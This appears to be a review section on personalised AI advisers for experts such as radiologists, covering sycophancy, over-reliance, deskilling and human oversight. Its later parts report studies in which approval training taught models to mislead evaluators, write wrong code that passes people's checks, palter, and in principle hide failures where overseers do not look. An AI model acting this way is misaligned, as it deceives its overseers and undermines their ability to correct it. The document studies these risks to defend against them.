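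The newest of these models are from *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), which trained a 128-number vector for each of eight grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen. On games held back from training, each player's own vector fitted his moves better than the general model or any of the other seven vectors did. This is strong evidence that the vectors captured something individual. But they raised the probability given to the actual move by only about 0.7% on average, for example from 50% to 50.3%. About a third of that gain remained with another grandmaster's vector, so part of it reflects what these players have in common.

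Radiologists probably resemble the grandmasters in this respect, because they are usually right and their individual errors are rare. Improving the general model might then help more than personalising it. The Maia-3 model in *Chessformer* (2026) uses no information about the players except their ratings and matches 57.1% of moves, according to Hanna. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the test positions differ. A better general model does, however, help every player, including those with no record.

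### How much prediction an adviser needs

Tang and colleagues note that the best possible accuracy in predicting amateurs' moves is far below 100%, because a player may choose a different move when the same position comes up again. They don't measure this limit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the models.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move accuracy is too strict for this reason, and instead compare the overall pattern of a model's moves with the champion's. When they added a search that looks ahead, the divergence between the two patterns fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical, but accuracy on individual moves fell to 26.3%. They caution that the search may simply have smoothed out differences. In any case, this would be a bad trade for an adviser. If a simulated radiologist missed as many pneumothoraces as the real one but on different films,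 it would trigger warnings at the wrong times.

But an adviser only needs a reliable error rate for a kind of case that it can recognise, not a prediction of each decision. For example, it is enough to know that this radiologist misses 70% of small pneumothoraces when a fracture is visible, even if nobody can say which ones. The 21% risk in the earlier example justified a sentence about the edge of the lung, although on most such films there would have been nothing to miss. Estimating an error rate is much easier than predicting her next report, although 20 such films still leave the rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

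### A separate adviser model

The last method trains a small language model to write advice for a large one. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this method Advisor Models. They designed it for commercial models whose parameters customers can't change. The small model reads each task and writes advice, the large model completes the task with that advice in its prompt, and a program scores the result. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to write advice that leads to higher scores.

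For the radiologist, the small model might write "start with the edge of the left lung, then give the rib one sentence", and the large model would follow that instruction when writing the guidance. The small model could learn how her needs vary from film to film without anyone writing examples of good advice. But each attempt needs a score, which should depend on whether she then makes the right diagnosis. If a decision simulator supplied the scores instead, the small model could learn to exploit the simulator's errors, just as a generator can learn to exploit the errors of SLOG's surrogate.

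Asawa and colleagues tested personalisation by having GPT-4o mini write reviews of books and films for named users. Each user had a hidden preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words, and a second, small model recommended how long each review should be. Before training, the small model made up preferences, recommending 500 to 600 words for a user called Matei, who wanted ten. After training, it recommended eight to ten.

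In a larger test there were 100 simulated individuals, each with a randomly assigned length, ten training examples and five test examples. The reward was

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{|\text{actual length}-\text{preferred length}|}{\text{preferred length}}}.$$

GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 without advice and 0.85 with the trained adviser, which corresponds to a review about 18% too long or too short. Listing everyone's preferences in the prompt gave only 0.63, but this is a poor test of written profiles because GPT-4o mini had to find the right entry among 100. A real system would include only the profile of the person it was writing for.

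### Why steering a model is easier than helping an expert

Each of the 100 individuals was a name paired with a number. The small model's advice always went to GPT-4o mini, and only the scoring formula changed from one individual to the next. The test therefore shows that a small model can discover hidden preferences, but not that it can adapt to people who respond differently to the same advice.

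GPT-4o mini was also trained to follow instructions, so it will usually write about ten words if the advice asks for ten. But a radiologist who reads "check the edge of the left lung" may look and see nothing, or may have already stopped reading the scan after finding a fracture. A person could also simply state a preferred length, but not a blind spot.

The amount of practice is also unrealistic. Training went through each individual's ten examples ten times. Asawa and colleagues assume eight attempts per example in a cost estimate. If the small model made that many each time, it received about 80 scores on each example and 800 per individual. A radiologist asked to read the same film 80 times would remember it long before the last reading.

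Another result suggests that the advice was not closely fitted to the model it was trained with. When Asawa and colleagues gave the advice trained with GPT-4o mini to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the average reward for review length rose from 0.433 to 0.836. Being able to move advice between models is convenient, but the transfer worked here because any capable model can follow a word count.

A test on tax calculations comes closer to an expert's situation. The large model, GPT-4.1 mini, attempted an answer, the small model commented on it, and the large model revised it. Alone, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time. Comments from the untrained small model reduced this to 52.0%, and comments from the trained one raised it to 76.8%. So reinforcement learning that scores the final answer can turn harmful advice into useful advice. However, the small model was trained to advise one model on one task,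 and a human expert, unlike that model, can get tired or lose trust in the adviser.

### Measuring whether advice fits its recipient

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, try to measure whether advice adapts to its recipient. One language model (the actor) attempts a problem, another (the coach) reads the attempt and writes notes, and the actor tries again. Training changes only the coach, which is rewarded when the new attempt is correct. On maths problems, Qwen3-4B, as the actor, was right 67.7% of the time without notes, 74.4% with an untrained coach's notes and 78.6% with a trained coach's.

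To measure the fit, Chen and colleagues calculate how predictable the actor's new answer is to the actor itself:

$$-\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_n}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities that the actor assigned to those tokens as it wrote them, with the problem and the coach's notes in its context. The formula gives a low value when these probabilities are high. The value was lower with trained coaches than with untrained ones, and the gap widened during training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the coach had learned to prompt reasoning that comes naturally to its actor.

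But they also give a second explanation, that the trained coach provides clearer cues. Clear notes could make any actor more certain, and so could notes that contain the answer. In a game where the actor crosses a grid with hidden holes, a coach rewarded for success on the same map wrote down the holes' locations and the full route. Those notes are a recommendation that would work for almost any actor. A coach rewarded for success on other maps wrote general rules for finding a safe path, which is closer to teaching.

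Exchanging coaches between actors would separate the effect of how well a coach fits its actor from the general quality of its advice. Suppose actor A is right 80% of the time with A's coach and 76% with B's, while actor B is right 70% of the time with B's coach and 68% with A's. The actors do four and two points better with their own coaches, so fit adds three points on average. If A's coach were better for both actors equally, that would raise A's difference and lower B's by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

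Hanna's comparison of grandmasters' vectors is an exchange of this kind, although for prediction rather than advice. Two radiologists could also exchange advisers and read films with confirmed diagnoses. The test would have to measure their accuracy, because nobody can calculate how probable a radiologist found her own report.

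## How personalisation can lead to over-reliance and loss of skill

A radiologist may read films more accurately with an AI adviser personalised to her than with one personalised to a colleague, yet still come to rely on it too much. The adviser could learn her opinions and confirm them. She could trust it because it seems to know her, or lose skill at the tasks it does for her. Most of the evidence comes from studies of language models with students, lay volunteers or simulated users. The main study of skills lost through lack of practice followed experienced doctors, but the AI they used was neither a language model nor personalised.

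### One record, two uses

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. A model that advises an expert needs a record of her past decisions to correct her, but it can also infer from that record what she would like to hear.

Take the radiologist who missed 14 of 20 small pneumothoraces on films that also showed a rib fracture. An image model gives another such film a 30% chance of showing a pneumothorax, and she writes "no pneumothorax" before seeing any advice. The adviser should lower its estimate somewhat, because she has looked at the film. Suppose she never reports a pneumothorax that isn't there and her errors are independent of the image model's. Bayes' rule then gives

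$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.7\times1}=23\%.$$

If a colleague who misses only 15% of small pneumothoraces had written the same words, the chance would fall to 6%. Because of her record, the adviser should give her "no" much less weight than his and describe the edge of the lung anyway.

A sycophantic adviser would use the record to predict that she expects a normal lung, and would not mention the lung. Both advisers have the same information about her, but their training and instructions determine how they use it.

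### What models do with a user's history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be at fault. The models answered with no background, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

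| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. Two other results support this. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the researchers are right, a designer could remove much of the problem by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

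A subtler form of sycophancy did depend on knowing the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political topics, their explanations moved closer to a student's views only if the models had inferred those views correctly. A good adviser would know a radiologist's views very well, so its description of a film could drift towards her usual reading of films without it ever saying that it agrees with her.

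Some tests of sycophancy wrongly penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by writing 3,298 messages whose claims they had labelled in advance as wrong, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the claim called for a challenge. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a hospital's choice of model could matter more than whether it uses a profile.

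A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long technical conversation reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. The user's own profile increased it by 6.97 points, but by only 3.87 when that conversation came between the profile and the message. The users were synthetic and the messages invited agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to context, not how often they would agree inappropriately at work.

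Even without a user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. An adviser's record of when an expert accepts or rejects advice would show which kind of user she is. TeamRules stays silent with an expert who rejects advice, whereas a language model might agree with her.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy in training. Preference training is often blamed, but the responses that people preferred in three large datasets were only slightly more agreeable than the alternatives, often in cases where the user was right. Automated scoring might be a bigger risk. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for "user-centricity", the rules rewarded treating the user "as the authority on their own situation". They trained a small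 Llama model with rules for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules rewarded the opposite of each value. A designer who told an automated judge to reward guidance that "respects the radiologist's expertise" could also encourage sycophancy.

### Memories that pass for evidence

Remembering a user's opinion can also change a model's answer to a factual question. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions with and without a plausible but misleading memory from the user, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With the memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the misleading claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

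One benchmark separates memories that should affect a model's answer from those that should not. For example, a radiologist's preference for two-line notes should affect every note. Her belief that faint lines beside the chest wall are usually skin folds should not affect how the model reads today's film, even though a search of her records would rank that belief as highly relevant. Storing the confirmed diagnosis with each of her reports would at least give the model a record of how often the belief had been wrong.

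*OP-Bench* (2026) adds the case in which a model confirms a memory it doesn't have. If the radiologist says the adviser agreed with her about a similar film last month, the adviser should check its records before relying on that agreement.

### Evidence that personalisation can make a model more critical

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found the opposite effect in one setting. Kelley and Riedl compared nine models' responses with and without a randomly generated description of the user, covering traits such as age, education and personality. They used a language model to judge which response in each pair accepted the user's view of the problem more readily. If personalisation had no effect, the personalised response would be chosen 50% of the time.

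When users asked for personal advice, the personalised response was more accepting in only 26.8% of pairs. It usually offered more emotional support but questioned the user's account more. But in debates, the personalised response was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs.

Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation made no difference to how the models assigned blame (50.3%) in moral conflicts from the same forum that Jain, Park and colleagues used. The two studies' results may differ because Kelley and Riedl did not instruct the models to use the description. That would fit the suspicion that the instruction to personalise causes much of the harm.

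If the model writes its guidance after the radiologist has recorded "no pneumothorax", the exchange is more like a debate than advice, and personalisation made models give way in debates. To avoid this, the hospital could record her first judgement but hide it from the model that writes the guidance. A separate program could do the Bayes calculation above and tell that model only which part of the film to describe.

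The profiles in these experiments contained opinions, traits and past conversations, which give a model plenty to agree with but little to correct. None included a record of the person's errors with the correct answers. Such a record might lead to less sycophancy, but nobody has tested this with experts.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

An adviser that doesn't agree with people could also lead them to rely on it too much, if they trust it because it has personal information about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you* with 992 lay volunteers, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a chatbot with no personal information, a summary of their answers to a long survey, or summaries of their earlier conversations.

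People rated both chatbots as more personalised than the non-personalised one, by 0.67 standard deviations for the chatbot with conversation summaries and 0.79 for the one with survey answers. Personalisation did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or consider it more competent or useful, although all three ratings rose over the five days in every group.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the conversation group and 0.41 lower in the survey group than in the group without personalisation. On the first day, the conversation group's chatbot had an instruction to personalise but no memories to use, so the instruction probably caused that group's reluctance. Willingness rose in all groups during the week, fastest in the survey group.

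After the last session, participants took a test of over-reliance in which an AI suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses. The conversation group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation (95% confidence interval about −0.27 to 0.51), and the survey group accepted 0.17 more (about −0.22 to 0.56), but neither difference was statistically significant.

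The conversation group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions (p = 0.027). But Akbulut and colleagues did not correct this result for multiple comparisons, and accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake in itself.

The study is good evidence against a large effect of personalisation on trust within a week. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance at work, because an impossible use for a household item is much easier to spot than a plausible but wrong description of a lung. The test also did not cover relationships, the subject the chatbots had advised on all week. The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but about 330 per group finished, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

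If trust grows mainly through repeated use, radiologists will probably come to trust any adviser more as they use it every day. People may also turn to each other less. After the five days, participants without personalisation and those in the conversation group were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group remained comfortable asking friends and subject-matter experts. A radiologist who stopped showing difficult films to colleagues would lose one of her best chances to catch the adviser's mistakes.

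### Trust and the quality of advice

Stable trust is reassuring only if the advice is good. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60. Each participant played an investor from a written description. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them. The participants ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

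The table shows how closely participants' rankings matched a financial expert's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An interview counted as successful if the model captured more than half of the investor's preferences. The "extroverted" and "conscientious" advisers were personalised and were also instructed to adopt those personalities.

| Adviser | All participants | Successful interview | Failed interview |
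|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps when the profile is accurate and misleads people when it is not. The benefit after a successful interview is statistically significant. The harm is less certain because, judging from the averages, only about seven people had a failed interview with the plain personalised adviser. Chance alone could produce a figure of −0.23 in a group that small. Those people may also have ranked the shares badly for the same reason their interviews failed, since some participants confused basic terms such as "growth" and "value" shares.

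Although the personalised advice was better, participants did not trust the adviser noticeably more. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in its competence at 5.69 both with and without personalisation. Their emotional trust was 5.24 with it and 5.10 without it, which is not a significant difference.

The paper also reports that people were keener to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.89, p = 0.005). Its more alarming claim is that they trusted this adviser more although its advice was worse. But emotional trust was significantly higher only among people whose interviews had both succeeded, and the difference in the quality of advice may not be real. The correlation between a random ranking of four shares and the expert's ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.58. With about 30 people, the difference between two such average correlations therefore has a standard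 error of about 0.15, and the observed difference was 0.14.

The experiment shows that people can prefer an adviser for its manner without noticing how good its advice is. It doesn't establish that they prefer worse advice, but the extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, which is some reason to think its advice was worse.

### Whether experts are safer

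Participants in both studies had little knowledge to help them check what they read, and the investors were not risking their own money. A radiologist, by contrast, can look at the film and has seen thousands of others, so she may notice at once if a rib is described wrongly.

Personalisation directs advice to the cases an expert is worst at. If a radiologist tends to overlook small pneumothoraces, an adviser fitted to her will comment mostly on the edge of the lung, where she is least able to tell a good description from a bad one. Her expertise therefore gives her the least protection against bad advice in the cases where she receives the most advice. General training in AI errors may not be enough either, since physicians in the Pakistani trial had received it and the planted errors still affected their diagnoses.

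The danger of a wrong profile probably applies to experts too. Investors supplied some of the wrong information themselves, and the model invented some of the rest. A radiologist who described her own weaknesses inaccurately could likewise cause the adviser to focus on the wrong part of the film.

### Lost practice in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when AI does part of their work comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

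In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they carried out without the software, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The date of each examination determined whether the endoscopist used the software, so endoscopists could not have saved it for the difficult patients. But the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, and no centres without AI served as controls. The patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not remove. The endoscopists were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one, and endoscopists find fewer adenomas when they hurry.

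The detection rate in the later period was 25.3% even with the software switched on, below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. The endoscopists may have lost some skill, with the software only partly making up for it. Equally, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection rates in the later period.

The confidence interval is probably also too narrow. It is almost exactly the interval obtained by treating every patient as independent, but each of the 19 endoscopists examined many patients, and some endoscopists find far more adenomas than others.

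Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with years of experience to lose an ability. They may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without the AI. A reminder might restore their attention, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study can't show which happened, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

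The software gave every endoscopist the same kind of help. A personalised adviser would help each expert most with the findings they were already weakest at, so they would lose the most practice on those findings.

Such a loss of skill could make the adviser look more useful. Alice, from the earlier example, is right on 70% of B cases alone and 79% with an adviser that is right on 85%. Suppose she stops searching those cases properly and her unaided accuracy falls to 60%. If she still accepts 60% of the advice that contradicts her, her accuracy with advice falls to 75%. The adviser's measured benefit, however, grows from 9 points to 15, so an adviser that updates her error profile would estimate that she needs its advice more than before.

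### The case for saying less

Personalisation might also protect an expert, because a personalised adviser can withhold advice on the kinds of case she judges well. In 100 A cases and 100 B cases, the general adviser contradicts a correct judgement by Alice about 25 times. She accepts its advice 60% of the time, so she changes about 15 correct judgements to wrong ones. If it advises her only on B cases, that number falls to about 6, and she still practises judging every A case unaided.

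This is a strong argument, although the evidence that such advisers work comes mainly from simulated experts. Withholding advice means Alice sees wrong advice less often, but when the advice she does see wrongly contradicts her, she still follows it 60% of the time. Withholding advice also does nothing to preserve her skill on B cases, where she has the most to lose.

An adviser's silence can also mislead a doctor reading chest X-rays. Suppose 10% of the films show a pneumothorax, and the adviser comments on the lung in 90% of those films and 10% of the others. When it does not comment on the lung, the chance of a pneumothorax is only about 1%, so she has good reason to search less carefully. But if it does not comment because it is personalised to leave out findings she is good at spotting, the chance is still 10%. She cannot tell these two cases apart, so the adviser should list the findings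 on which it is withholding advice.

Help that makes the expert think first, or that aims to teach her, might preserve more of her skill in the cases where she is weak. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggest that improving someone's decisions is much easier than improving their learning.

### How to measure over-reliance

A direct measurement of over-reliance needs cases with advice known to be wrong and the expert's first judgement from before she saw it, which shows whether she would have been right alone:

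$$\text{over-reliance rate}=\frac{\text{first judgement right, advice wrong, final decision follows advice}}{\text{first judgement right, advice wrong}}.$$

When guidance doesn't recommend a specific decision, researchers have to specify in advance which mistake a misleading text could cause, such as missing a pneumothorax after reading a note that describes a line on the X-ray as a skin fold. Some of the wrong advice should mislead by leaving information out.

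People also change their minds without advice. Suppose a radiologist abandons 12% of her correct judgements after receiving wrong advice, and 3% after a second look at similar films with no advice. The wrong advice then accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points.

Everyday work produces few cases in which the expert's own judgement is correct and the advice is wrong. If an expert is right 90% of the time, the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, only 4.5 films in 100 will meet both conditions, and it would take about 1,100 films to find 50. Planting errors in advice about archived films is quicker and puts no patient at risk. The planted errors should be rare and resemble the adviser's real ones, or the expert will become more suspicious than she is at work.

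Asking for a first judgement is itself a form of cognitive forcing and may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to measure. On a random share of films, the adviser should therefore appear immediately, as it would on a busy day. Nobody then knows what the expert would have decided on a given film, but her accuracy on comparable unaided films provides an estimate. If $h$ is her unaided accuracy, $w$ is her accuracy with wrong advice, and wrong advice never corrects a mistake, the over-reliance rate is

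$$1-\frac{w}{h}.$$

If she is right on 80% of the films alone and 60% with wrong advice, she abandons a quarter of her correct judgements.

Regular unaided cases are also the only way to notice that her skill is declining, but a decline would show up slowly in one person's ordinary work. If her accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, she would need about 350 unaided cases before the drop and another 350 after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If she were tested on difficult films of the kind the adviser usually helps with, and her accuracy fell from 70% to 55%, she would need about 80 before and 80 after.

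### When accuracy and over-reliance rise together

Average accuracy can't replace these measurements. Suppose a radiologist's first judgement is right on 800 of 1,000 films, and the adviser is right on 85% of films whether or not she is right. It contradicts 120 of her correct judgements and 170 of her mistakes. The hospital then rewrites the adviser's notes in the style she finds most convincing, without making them any more accurate.

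| | Standard notes | Personalised notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contradictions she accepts | 40% of 170 = 68 | 80% of 170 = 136 |
| Wrong contradictions she accepts (over-reliance) | 20% of 120 = 24 | 50% of 120 = 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 800 + 68 − 24 = 844 | 800 + 136 − 60 = 876 |

Her accuracy rises from 84.4% to 87.6%, while her over-reliance rate rises from 20% to 50%. The personalised notes are a success for these 1,000 films, but a trial that reported only accuracy would not show the increase in over-reliance.

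The notes remain an improvement only while the adviser is right on more than 75% of films. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the adviser's accuracy falls to 60%, her accuracy drops to 78.4% with the standard notes and 73.6% with the personalised ones, compared with 80% with no adviser.

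## Effects on human oversight

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice an AI system's errors and correct or stop it. The hospital with the new scanner would probably rely on the radiologist to notice that her adviser had become less accurate. In learning to guide, she is often the only person who reads the guidance on her films, so she has to catch the mistakes of an adviser that influences her own judgement. The same problem arises when an adviser helps her check another system, such as software that drafts reports for her to sign.

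Personalisation may weaken oversight because an overseer catches an error only if she doesn't make the same one, and a personalised adviser affects which errors she makes. If training rewards the adviser for her approval, an error she overlooks gets the same reward as a correct answer, so training doesn't discourage it.

### How many errors get through

If a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the overseer misses a share $m$ of its errors, a share $e\,m$ of all cases contains an undetected error. With a 10% error rate and an overseer who misses 20% of errors, 2% of cases contain an undetected error. If advice raises the overseer's miss rate to 60%, that figure rises to 6% at the same error rate.

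The radiologist's misses can also rise this much without her becoming worse at anything. Suppose the software drafts reports on 1,200 films and gets 120 of them wrong. She overlooks 10% of most kinds of error, but 70% of those where the draft omits a small pneumothorax on a film with a rib fracture.

| Where the software's errors fall | Errors she usually catches | Pneumothorax omitted, rib fractured | Undetected |
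|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly elsewhere | 10 of 100 missed | 14 of 20 missed | 24 films (2%) |
| Mostly in her blind spot | 2 of 20 missed | 70 of 100 missed | 72 films (6%) |

The hospital's records would make the software appear to have improved, because the number of errors she catches would fall from 96 to 48. But three times as many of the software's errors would reach patients.

### What approval rewards

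Suppose the radiologist approves every correct draft, and every wrong draft whose error she misses. Her approval rate is then

$$1-e(1-m).$$

If an expert approves every answer unless she notices an error, a developer can raise her approval rate by reducing the system's errors or by making them harder for her to notice. A version that is wrong 10% of the time, with 20% of its errors missed, gets 92% approval. Another that is wrong 12% of the time, with 60% of its errors missed, gets 95.2%. Training on approval would favour the second version, even if nobody intended this, although 7.2% of its answers contain errors she misses, compared with 2% for the first.

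Training a model on approvals pooled from many people gives some protection against one person's blind spots. If a radiologist overlooks 70% of pneumothoraces on films that also show a fracture, a model trained only on her approvals would be rewarded 70% of the time when it omitted a pneumothorax on such a film. If the approvals were averaged over her and 49 colleagues, who overlook about 15%, it would be rewarded 16% of the time.

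### Explanations that steer decisions

There is experimental evidence that a model of human behaviour can be used to steer people's decisions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used such a model to adjust the explanations shown with an AI's recommendations, but not the recommendations themselves. Lay participants judged people's incomes, defendants' risk of reoffending, and whether short texts were biased or toxic. The model represented an average participant on each task, and neither it nor the AI giving the recommendations was a personalised language model.

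When the researchers adjusted the explanations to help participants, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, judging toxicity, participants were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations, so there was less room to improve. When the researchers acted as a hostile party, participants' decisions became significantly less fair between groups in three tasks, for example between men and women when judging incomes.

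Participants did not rate the adjusted explanations as significantly less transparent, useful or trustworthy than ordinary ones, whether the aim was to help or to harm. But each participant saw only one kind, so they had nothing to compare it with. A radiologist with a personal adviser is in the same position, because she doesn't see what it would write for anyone else.

### What approval training has done to human evaluators

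Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the effects of rewarding approval. Besides the reading task described earlier, they had ten students with Python experience judge whether a model's programs were correct, and the students could run each program and write their own tests. After the model was trained on a reward that imitated how people check programs, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

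Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds, compared with 540). The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. The model had learned to pass the checks people tended to make, as the oversight argument predicts.

The reading results are less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short. They estimate that nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the passage. When they used full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy to over 70% and the problem disappeared. However, they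 repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, but they doubt that it explains most of that task's result.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to read a long article. This makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It may still be informative about cases where the model cannot easily find the right answer and the judge cannot check it, which could include a faint pneumothorax in a radiologist's blind spot. Even this is doubtful, because the newer model did not reproduce the original pattern when Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again.

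Later work is consistent with the programming result. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training increased the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and made four kinds of misleading language more common in a test with a marketplace scenario. One was paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. An adviser would be paltering if it described a rib accurately and at length to a radiologist who tends to stop searching once she has found a fracture.

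### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities oversight requires. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. A user who has to approve one action after another gets tired and begins to approve without reading. She also does less of the underlying work herself, and so loses some of the skill she needs to spot a mistake.

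Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop in which the human rater becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". If developers treat hasty approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries receive even less scrutiny, which leads to more hasty approvals.

This is a position paper with no experiment, and it presents the loop as a possibility. Its evidence of declining skill comes from other studies and users' own reports, some of them about tools quite unlike a radiologist's adviser. The colonoscopy study fits the claim about lost skill, but it can't support the one about the loop because its software didn't adapt to the endoscopists.

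If training on human approvals teaches an adviser what tired overseers will accept, personalisation could strengthen that effect. An adviser trained on one radiologist's approvals might learn that she accepts short, confident notes at the end of a long shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a system's style changes as its overseer tires. They also suggest using approvals in training only if developers audit those approvals against independent measures of how well people were checking.

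### Rewarding correct decisions

An obvious reply to this argument is to reward correct decisions instead of approval, as Shu and colleagues do with HD-RL. If the radiologist corrects every error she notices, the reward becomes $1-e\,m$. The version with the 10% error rate then scores 98% and the other 92.8%, so training favours the version that leads to more correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues tested a similar change by rewarding the model for being correct. Its answers became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had after training on approval. On the reading task, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

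But this reward needs correct answers from a source other than the radiologist. Suppose a hospital has them for a share $c$ of its films and counts her approval as success on the rest. Comparing the same two versions, training picks the better one only if

$$0.98c+0.92(1-c)>0.928c+0.952(1-c),$$

which requires confirmed answers for more than 38% of films. The hospital could train on the confirmed films alone, but like the biopsy records described earlier, they would leave out most of the errors that nobody noticed.

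When no reference answer exists, Banerjee and colleagues suggest asking a second expert to rate the decisions. Their rating is still a form of approval, but the second expert may have different blind spots.

Even with perfect answers, a reward for correct decisions improves decisions under present conditions but may not preserve oversight. It would favour the persuasive notes in the example that ended the previous section, which raised both accuracy and over-reliance. Those notes added 68 corrected mistakes and 36 new ones, so the reward would favour the standard notes only if it weighted a mistake caused by wrong advice at least 1.9 times as heavily as a missed correction. Choosing that weight means deciding how much accuracy to give up now so that the radiologist can still catch the adviser's errors if the adviser gets worse.

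### Separating the adviser from the system it helps to check

Another reply is to use separate models for the drafts and the advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an AI system if they benefit from approving its output. By the same principle, the model that helps the radiologist check drafts should not be rewarded when she signs one. The drafting model should also have no access to her error profile, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

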